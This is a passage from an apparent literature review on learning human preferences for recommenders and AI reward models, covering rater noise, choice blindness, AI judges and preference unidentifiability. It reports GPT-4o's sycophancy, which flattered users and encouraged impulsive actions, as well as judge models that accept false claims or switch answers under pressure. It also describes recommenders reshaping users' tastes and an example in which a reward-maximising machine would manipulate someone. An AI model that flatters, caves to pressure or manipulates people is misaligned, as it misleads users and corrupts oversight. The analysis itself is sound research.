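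Agan and colleagues reply that users didn't know the study was about race, which none of the 50 they asked had guessed, and that hiding a preference would have meant keeping track of ratings across dozens of posts. These are good reasons to doubt that many users deliberately adjusted their answers. The researchers also argue that the same wish to look good should have affected the friend suggestions, where they found no bias. This is less convincing, because people have little reason to worry about making a bad impression when they say how familiar somebody is.

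Some evidence suggests that stated preferences contain useful information about later behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts to help rank content can make users more likely to keep coming back. This effect would be surprising if the answers were only attempts to look good, but it does not show that the answers are right whenever they conflict with clicks.

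This matters for a correction that Agan and colleagues propose. A platform would survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than their ratings suggest, and adjust the ranking for everyone. The method needs few answers but relies on their being correct, so any distortion in them would enter the ranking. A version without survey answers would compare a more automatic action, such as pausing on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting on it. The results from X suggest caution here too, because a deliberate comment may be an objection.

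In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) take as their target what a person would choose after careful thought, with all the information available at the time, rather than clicks or survey answers. To test whether a choice meets this standard, they propose giving a random sample of people more information and suggestions. Someone whose choice already reflects considered judgement should be less likely to change it. However, someone who is stubborn or ignores the new information would also pass this test.

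### Using a service because others do

People's use of a platform can also be a poor guide to what they want even when they are neither impulsive nor mistaken. A student may use TikTok because everyone she knows uses it, while wishing that none of them did.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among US college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks. A computer picked the amount on offer, so students had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for more could lose them the deal but couldn't raise the payment. The researchers then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the university would give up their accounts together.

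| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others had been offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would *pay* for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

To see how one person can give both answers, let a be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and b the value of staying off it while others use it, both relative to a world where nobody uses it. Quitting alone costs a − b, which is $55 on average. Quitting together costs a, which is −$24 on average, so b is −$79. Compared with having no TikTok, then, using it is $24 worse and being left out is $79 worse. An analyst who looked only at use, or only at the $55, would conclude that these students were glad TikTok existed.

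The figures may not apply to students in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about navigation apps, to check whether students just disliked technology companies or liked the idea of everybody putting down their phones. Students placed a large positive value on navigation apps even when everyone would lose them.

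People who want everyone to leave social media may still not find it worthwhile to leave first. In a May 2026 brief, the Becker Friedman Institute reports that about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the country's social media ban. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought it worthwhile to comply themselves.

### Recommenders that change tastes

A recommender can also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. Suppose a viewer at first clicks on half the cooking videos and half the angry political videos that a service offers her. The service then shows her mostly political ones, and three months later she clicks on 90% of them. Her clicks could be the same whether the service discovered a taste for politics she already had or gave her a new one.

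Ashton and Franklin note that a system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to cause such changes, and that a recommender can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. This viewer used to click on political videos about half the time and now clicks nine times in ten, so a program that always predicts a click will be right more often than before. Researchers have produced this effect in simulations, which show that it can happen but not how often it happens to real users.

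A service could learn more by showing a different mix to a random group of similar viewers, and later offering everybody the same videos. If the groups then clicked differently, the earlier mix must have changed something about the viewers. But the service still wouldn't know whether they minded the change. Some researchers have proposed basing recommendations on the preferences a user would have had without the system. Others would penalise a system for changing preferences in ways that random recommendations would not.

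Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes to their preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They want recommenders to learn *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Clicks alone won't distinguish someone who enjoys a thing from someone who enjoys it but wishes they didn't. A recommender could ask before serving content that is likely to change a person's tastes, but Ashton and Franklin admit that it might also change the person's meta-preferences. The earlier question of how much authority a manipulated preference has would then apply to meta-preferences too.

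### ChatGPT's sycophancy problem

The same difficulties arise when people rate a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these ratings could favour agreeable answers. It believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and several things changed at once, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

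OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. We would expect this if the ratings were part of the cause, because the A/B tests also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

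A thumbs-up usually takes more thought than pausing on a video, so impulse may not be the main explanation. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may sincerely like an encouraging answer and rate it before finding out whether the advice was good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with users who come to regret taking the advice, but not with those who never discover it was bad.

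## Do raters' labels record preferences, and whose?

Unlike ChatGPT's users, who rated answers to their own questions, paid raters compare answers to other people's questions. They often have to pick one answer to reach the next pair, whether or not they prefer it. A rater may have no preference, form one on the spot, or understand the question differently from the developer. Some raters ask a language model to choose for them, and some developers use one instead of human raters.

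### Answers without settled preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on about sixty years of survey research and psychology.

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many of them seem to have had no stable view. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when respondents can choose "don't know".

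Other people form a preference while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic described how people build such *constructed preferences* from whichever considerations come to mind. The considerations are real, but different ones may come to mind next time. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also pick A over B in a direct choice and then give B the higher score. The same rater could therefore give opposite labels depending on whether a developer asks for choices or scores.

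People can also answer different questions without knowing it. A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers, and "Which answer is more helpful?" may not have it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about their divorce, and it offers two answers, a list of legal steps and a sympathetic reply. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the list, while another takes it to mean comforting and picks the sympathetic reply. The two might agree about which answer is more informative and which is more comforting. Asking them again won't reveal the problem, because each will give the same answer as before. The developer needs a clearer question in this case, but may need different reward models if raters really want different things. An analyst who has only the votes can't tell these situations apart, since both are cases of the hidden differences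 among raters that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied.

### Testing for a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers vary widely on repeated questions, about content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Answers change with the wording or the occasion, about content that raises real considerations | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
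| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the task, or raters understand the question differently | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Answers are stable, fit the rater's other answers and predict behaviour | Train on it, and preserve disagreements |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reorder the answers, or ask about related cases. Detecting different readings of a question requires other methods, such as interviewing raters or checking whether particular questions work differently across groups.

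The researchers then looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets where raters scored items out of 100. In PRISM, where raters scored chatbots' answers, the researchers found 44 cases where a rater had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

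These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The finding that non-attitudes occurred on generic content isn't independent, because the researchers used the content to classify the cases. They treated inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. A score can also change while the preference stays the same. A rater who scores everything 20 points lower the second time would still choose the same answer from every pair.

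In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of raters' paired scores for them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depends on wording. But a rater who knows little about reactors might have a settled dislike of nuclear accidents and still give the second request 0, because they wrongly believe it came from an engineer doing their job.

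The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. The paper's abstract presents the 13-point gap as an effect of removing raters, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap.

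Consistent raters may still be wrong. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and someone whose scores are all near the top of the scale has less room to vary than someone who uses the middle. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Removing inconsistent raters also removes people who see less harm on average, so it changes whose judgement the developer follows. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter may not exclude any particular group defined by those traits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

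### Variable answers as weak preferences

Choice models already allow people's answers to vary. If a rater picks A over B on 75% of occasions, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 1.1 higher than B's, and it seems reasonable to call this a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that the same percentage can arise in ways that a developer should treat differently.

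Suppose a rater always picks A when asked which answer is more helpful, and always picks B when asked which is more appropriate. If three-quarters of the questions ask about helpfulness, A wins 75% of the time. If the developer cuts that share to a quarter, A wins 25% of the time. A single reward difference fitted to these labels would depend on the developer's mix of questions as much as on the rater.

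Non-attitudes are harder to detect, as one of the few direct retests shows. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but in such a small sample that difference could be due to chance.

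If we count every mismatch as a reversal, at least two accounts explain the 68%:

- People have firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and toss a mental coin for the rest: 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.
- People have a weak preference about every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

On the first account, 64% of the labels carry no information, while on the second, every label carries some. Asking people a third time wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict that people will give the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs. With a fourth time, the predictions are 44% and 41%, and it would take roughly 2,000 pairs to tell them apart reliably. This gives Ghafouri and colleagues a good reason to look at the content of the answers as well as their consistency, even though doing so makes their classification less independent.

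Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, add carelessness to the choice model. A rater who treats a pair carefully chooses with the model's usual probability, and one who doesn't is equally likely to choose either answer. Honest raters can disagree, so there is no answer key to check them against, and Liu and colleagues propose checking raters for self-consistency instead. This should help find people who click at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer would pass. A careful rater with weak preferences could also look careless, as in the two accounts of the retest.

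Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a sufficiently rich noise model could fit many of these patterns, but they still want to keep the four kinds separate because developers need to handle them differently. Collecting more votes can average out random variation in a weak preference, but it can't create a preference that nobody had or clarify an ambiguous question.

### Raters who defended the wrong answer

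People can also lose track of what they chose. In experiments on *choice blindness*, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and confidently explained choices they had never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI-written answers.

Fifty people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer, stated that the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. For each participant, four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people pointed out none. One person had chosen an answer that explained how the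 planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models to classify the explanations, and checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had selected | 9% |
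| Reasons that fit the answer they had really selected | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer on the page | 21% |
| Something too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

In Wu's experiment, the swap came after the choice, so the result doesn't show that 91% of ordinary labels are meaningless. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection, and the system stores the choice as soon as the rater clicks. A participant could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which answer it was, especially as the page showed only one answer and didn't say whether it was A or B. Others may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object. The explanations fit the original choice in more than a third of the swaps, which is evidence that many participants had reasons for choosing as they did.

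The experiment shows that raters' explanations are a poor check on their labels, since in a fifth of cases people defended an answer they had just rejected. Asking raters to confirm their choices would probably catch few recording errors, at least if they saw only the answer they had supposedly chosen. The results may also mean that many participants had no strong preference between the answers. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, so we don't know whether they would have picked the same answer.

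Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing, unswapped labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. When Anthropic created the dataset, its researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. The low agreement could come from carelessness, non-attitudes or real differences in taste, and we can't tell which from agreement between different people.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

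Many developers now have language models compare answers, so Wu also tested 15 models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. This test was easier than the one for people, because the models' earlier responses were still in the conversation. When Wu asked the models for their choices without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

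In another version, Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen, but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Half of the 13 models with valid results switched at least 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. A developer who stores the judge's first choice and never challenges it would avoid both problems. But the result matters if a judge's instructions, or text in the answers, hint at which answer somebody wants to win.

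Wu then reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy in predicting the original labels. With 30% reversed, it lost 4.5 points, and with 50% reversed it did no better than chance.

Randomly reversing some labels can shrink a reward model's reward differences without lowering its accuracy. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and the developer reverses 30% of the labels at random. A then wins in 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, of the labels. A reward model will still put A first, so its accuracy on this pair stays the same, but the reward difference falls from 1 to 0.37. In Wu's experiment, the average reward difference halved with about 16% of labels wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

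Smaller differences make the reward model less useful for choosing among many answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. By the uncorrupted model's scores, the model trained on 50% reversed labels did no better than picking at random. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

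Reversing the 30% of labels where the reward difference was smallest did far more damage than reversing the 30% where it was largest. Wu finds this worrying because judgements are least stable on close calls. But the experiment reversed every label in the group, and undecided raters would get only about half of the close calls wrong. The 91% from the first experiment is the share of swaps people missed, so we can't treat it as the share of labels they got wrong.

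### When raters are under strain

A rater's preferences may also depend on how they feel at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. A reward model could learn this as if it were a general preference.

The paper uses a simple model to explain why collecting more labels might not remove the effect of strain. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward difference goes from 0 to 0.12. This happens even if raters judge independently. If they also share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material, their judgements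 may be correlated, which makes the estimate less precise. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 such raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from raters. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material, rather than from preference labelling. The paper offers a hypothesis and proposes an audit that would give AI models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings.

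The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one public model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that even a positive result wouldn't show that raters' strain was the cause, because a company might simply have trained its model to be warm. A direct test would need records of individual raters' choices over time and of what they had been reading, which companies generally keep private.

### People who ask a chatbot

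A label may also come from a worker's chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for between 33% and 46% of their summaries of medical texts, according to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write text, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share affected could be higher, because researchers can't reliably detect AI-written text and those with more experience were more likely to have noticed it. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

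This evidence is about written text. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so workers have less reason to use AI for it, but those who did would be harder to catch. Researchers who noticed AI use relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast work, and a choice between answers has no writing style to examine. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that language models can make workers' output more alike. If this extends to choices, raters could appear to share a preference because they consulted the same chatbot.

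For some tasks, a developer might do better to use a language model openly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people sorted texts into categories for social science research. The models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while 165 online workers agreed with the coders less. But these tasks had written instructions for what counts as a correct answer, and a model can follow such instructions without any information about what people prefer.

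### Preferences passed between models

Developers often use one language model to write training examples for another. If they then use the first model as a judge, it may favour the model it helped to train. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then having the larger models judge the small models' answers.

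Li and colleagues measured how much more highly each judge rated its own "student" than another judge did. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. They averaged this excess over the two judges and their students. For one small model, the average excess was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends heavily on which models the developer uses.

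The judges generally couldn't recognise their students' writing when asked, but a simple program trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the students had acquired recognisable styles. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9% for GPT-4o and Gemini.

When the larger models supplied preference labels instead of writing the answers, the bias was only 5.2%. This figure is more relevant to a reward learned from AI judgements, but it comes from one small 2023 model and one pair of 2024 judges. Even weak leakage could mislead a developer who checks a model with the judge that labelled its training data, because the model and the judge would share preferences.

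### Correcting AI labels with human ones

AI labels are cheaper than human labels but may be biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People and the AI both label another 500 pairs, and the AI prefers the longer answer in 72% of them and people do in 60%. The AI's bias is about 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 12, or 58%.

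Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits the labels:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels)

The part in brackets uses only the pairs that have both kinds of label. If the answers in those pairs differ in kind from the rest, the method also reweights those pairs, much as inverse propensity weighting does. This reweighting needs positivity, because no weight can make up for a kind of answer that people never judged.

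The AI labels may add less precision than you would expect from their number. If people and the AI disagree about 20% of the 500 pairs in the example, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with 4.3 from the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree about only 12%, the margin falls to 3.0.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately biased an AI judge towards long summaries, so that it agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. They then trained a model to write summaries, using trusted labels for a fifth of the data. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time without the correction, 74.6% with it, and 81.6% when all the labels were trusted. The trusted labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for people and also decided which summaries won. With a GPT model as the judge, the correction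 raised the win rate from 71.9% to 74.1%.

This is a reasonable test of the statistics, which should work the same way whoever supplies the trusted labels, but it doesn't test how well the method would learn from people. The correction moves the model towards what the trusted labels record, which was Haiku's preferences in this experiment. With human labels, the correction would move the model towards the choices of the raters who happened to take part, including any choices they made without having a preference.

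### Whose preferences an AI label can represent

An AI judge's labels depend on its training and instructions, and they may not match any particular person's preferences. A developer can check how well they match by comparing the labels with that person's own choices.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 participants judge pairs of answers, only one of which drew on stored facts about the participant. When the model had ordinary instructions to use the facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. When it had instructions to personalise more, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

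An AI judge given the same facts correctly predicted people's strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and AI judges chose the personalised answer much more often than the participants did. Having many facts about a person apparently didn't enable the judges to predict how much that person wanted an answer to mention them.

A model trained on other participants' choices did better, at 72.8%. Its predictions have some claim to represent the person, because the researchers checked them against the person's choices between answers to their own questions. The check covers only ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, and only the pairs where they said one answer was much better. A developer who used the model for other kinds of people, or for pairs where the preference was weaker, would not know whether it predicts what those people want.

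## Can more data or a better model of the chooser settle what people prefer?

Being able to predict what each rater would choose in any situation isn't enough to work out what they prefer, because people with different preferences can behave identically if they also differ in how they pursue them. This would be true even if a developer had solved every problem described so far, so that the raters were real people who read carefully and the record listed every option they saw.

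### Three explanations of one habit

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

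Suppose Nadia can cycle to work or take the bus, and she always cycles. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for cycling | Reward for the bus | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Always cycles |
| Perverse: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Always cycles |
| Habit: cycles whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Always cycles |

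Someone who wants to help Nadia should repair her bicycle if the first account is right and hide it if the second is. If the third is right, she doesn't care either way.

All three accounts give Nadia's choices a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the accounts' relative probabilities unchanged. An analyst who starts out thinking the rational account is a thousand times as likely as the perverse one will still think so after observing ten years of her commutes. Asking Nadia doesn't help, because her answers are behaviour too. If she were perverse and hated cycling, she would say she loves it, because that answer is likely to keep her cycling.

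Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. They prove that any reward function still fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. This problem is more serious than the one in dynamic discrete choice, where an analyst who knows the planner can recover the reward function up to adjustments that don't affect behaviour (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

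A cautious helper can't avoid the problem either. If rewards run from −1 to 1, picking the wrong option for Nadia could reduce her reward by as much as 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. More generally, an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

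### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. We might expect this rule to exclude a perverse planner, which seems contrived. To test this, Mindermann and Armstrong measured an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Nadia does is a million bits long. No account of her can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function would also reproduce everything she does. The habit account adds only one line to this program, which sets every reward to zero, so it might be 1,000,020 bits long. Another short account makes her perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. This account implies that she has never made a mistake, so whenever she missed a train, she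 wanted to miss it.

An account most people would find reasonable has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how strong each of her biases is. If these details add 1,000 bits to the basic program, and each extra bit halves an account's starting probability, the reasonable account starts out 2^980 times less likely than the habit account.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this extra length but don't prove it, and it is the weakest step in the argument. They point out that biases come with a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, so the behaviour alone doesn't determine which account is reasonable. But the shortest program for Nadia's behaviour might already contain something like her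 real desires and the way she pursues them. The reasonable account would then be about as short as the others, though simplicity would still not favour it.

The argument about opposite preferences doesn't depend on this step. Anyone who has the right account can reverse every reward and make the planner pursue the lowest rewards instead of the highest. This adds only a few bits, so the opposite account is always about as simple. Someone could design a programming language in which the right account was a single digit, but only if they already knew the right account.

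In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the extreme accounts, but not the opposite of the right one, because reversing the planner and the reward function leaves each as complex as before.

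Armstrong's later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can distinguish the two theories, but engineers could use either. With preferences, the choice between accounts that make the same predictions has practical consequences, because one account leads a helper to repair the bicycle and another to hide it.

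### The assumptions people share

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that analysts need a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward function that they can't get from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model includes one such assumption, that people usually choose what they prefer. The preschoolers who watched Squirrel must have relied on something similar, because a puppet who hated red discs and always took what he hated would also have taken five red discs. For the same reason, Hosseini and colleagues had to assume that most experts were reliable.

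People work out each other's preferences every day and usually agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people share normative assumptions. This is plausible, because human minds are similar enough that we can often tell what someone wants by imagining ourselves in their place. An analyst can build the same assumptions into a program, so the theorem is no reason to doubt that Nadia likes cycling.

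However, agreement between people who share an assumption isn't independent evidence that the assumption is true. Nadia's own agreement counts for more, because she knows some of what went through her mind, but she also has to interpret it. People also agree least in the cases where an analyst most needs help. For example, nobody thinks Nadia is perverse, but people disagree about whether somebody who plans to eat fruit and then eats chocolate has made a mistake.

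A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a starker example. A machine might infer that a man who drinks coffee every day would rather not, and drinks it only because of some limitation. It might also infer that he wants heroin and is mistaken in never trying it, since he would seek more if he did. Both accounts can fit everything he does and differ only in which of his actions they count as irrational.

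The same kind of judgement goes into ordinary software. Programmers who build a clickbait filter collect headlines that people click on but, in the programmers' opinion, don't really want to read, and the filter learns that opinion. It may work well for users who share the opinion, but badly for users from another culture or for new kinds of content that nobody has reliable intuitions about.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. We could read any files we like from a hard disk if we chose a strange enough rule for decoding it, yet nobody doubts that there is a fact about which files are on it. But computer users have a settled rule, under which the files are whatever opens when they click on them. People have only a rough rule like this for preferences, and it doesn't settle the difficult cases.

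De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. We can also infer preferences from other preferences. Most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but we can be confident that they don't, because they value their health.

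De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for such cases. If Miriam values a vaccination only because it prevents flu, its value to her is the reduction in risk she expects multiplied by the value of avoiding flu. If she believes it cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 units to her, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 50, or 3 units.

This lets us infer many more preferences from a few known ones, and it excludes accounts in which somebody's preferences don't fit together. But it doesn't exclude the opposite of the right account. If Miriam were perverse, wanting flu and always doing what she valued least, she would value the vaccination at −3 and still have it. Somebody also learned that Ben hates anchovies by interpreting something he once said or did, on the assumption that he wasn't perverse.

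### Evidence from inside the chooser

If behaviour isn't enough, we might look at how the person reached the decision. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one very unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She calls, which ends the betting and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

Alice may want the money, in which case she looked at her cards and decided that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she noticed his confidence and decided that she would probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but she is acting sensibly under both.

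If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, Alice wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob. But we would have to be sure that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represented the chance of winning. Brains don't have labels at all, so neuroscientists who want to find the activity that represents wanting something need an independent way to tell when people want things, and they usually rely on what people do and say.

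Full provenance would help a great deal with Alice. If the record showed that she expected to win when she called, an analyst who assumed she was acting sensibly could conclude that she wanted the money. A complete record of people's options, beliefs and attention would also prevent many of the errors in earlier sections. But even a complete record of this kind would fit an Alice who expected to win, wanted to lose, and perversely called anyway. To rule this out, the record would have to describe her planner, which nobody could do without first deciding which parts of her mind were preferences and which were errors.

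The remaining uncertainty can even give a machine a reason to manipulate people. Suppose an advertising campaign could make Nadia take taxis everywhere. The machine is 99% sure that she would still really prefer to cycle, but thinks there is a 1% chance that she would then truly want taxis. Her life is worth 10 units to her without the campaign. With it, her life would be worth 9.8 if she still preferred cycling and 50 if she truly wanted taxis, because taxis are so easy to provide. The expected value of the campaign is:

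0.99 × 9.8 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.2

This is more than 10, so a machine that maximised expected reward would run the campaign.

### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

Even if we accept the usual assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer, any choice model built on it will be wrong in its details. Selecting the model that predicts behaviour most accurately can fail to find the best one, as Milli and Dragan's proof has already shown. Steinhardt and Evans explain, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, why this method may fail often when people have long-term goals.

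In one example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days. A model that accounts for her goal could be right every day, but if it has a few details wrong and misses two days, its accuracy is only 98%. An analyst who chose the more accurate model would conclude that she would be happy to do boring tasks forever.

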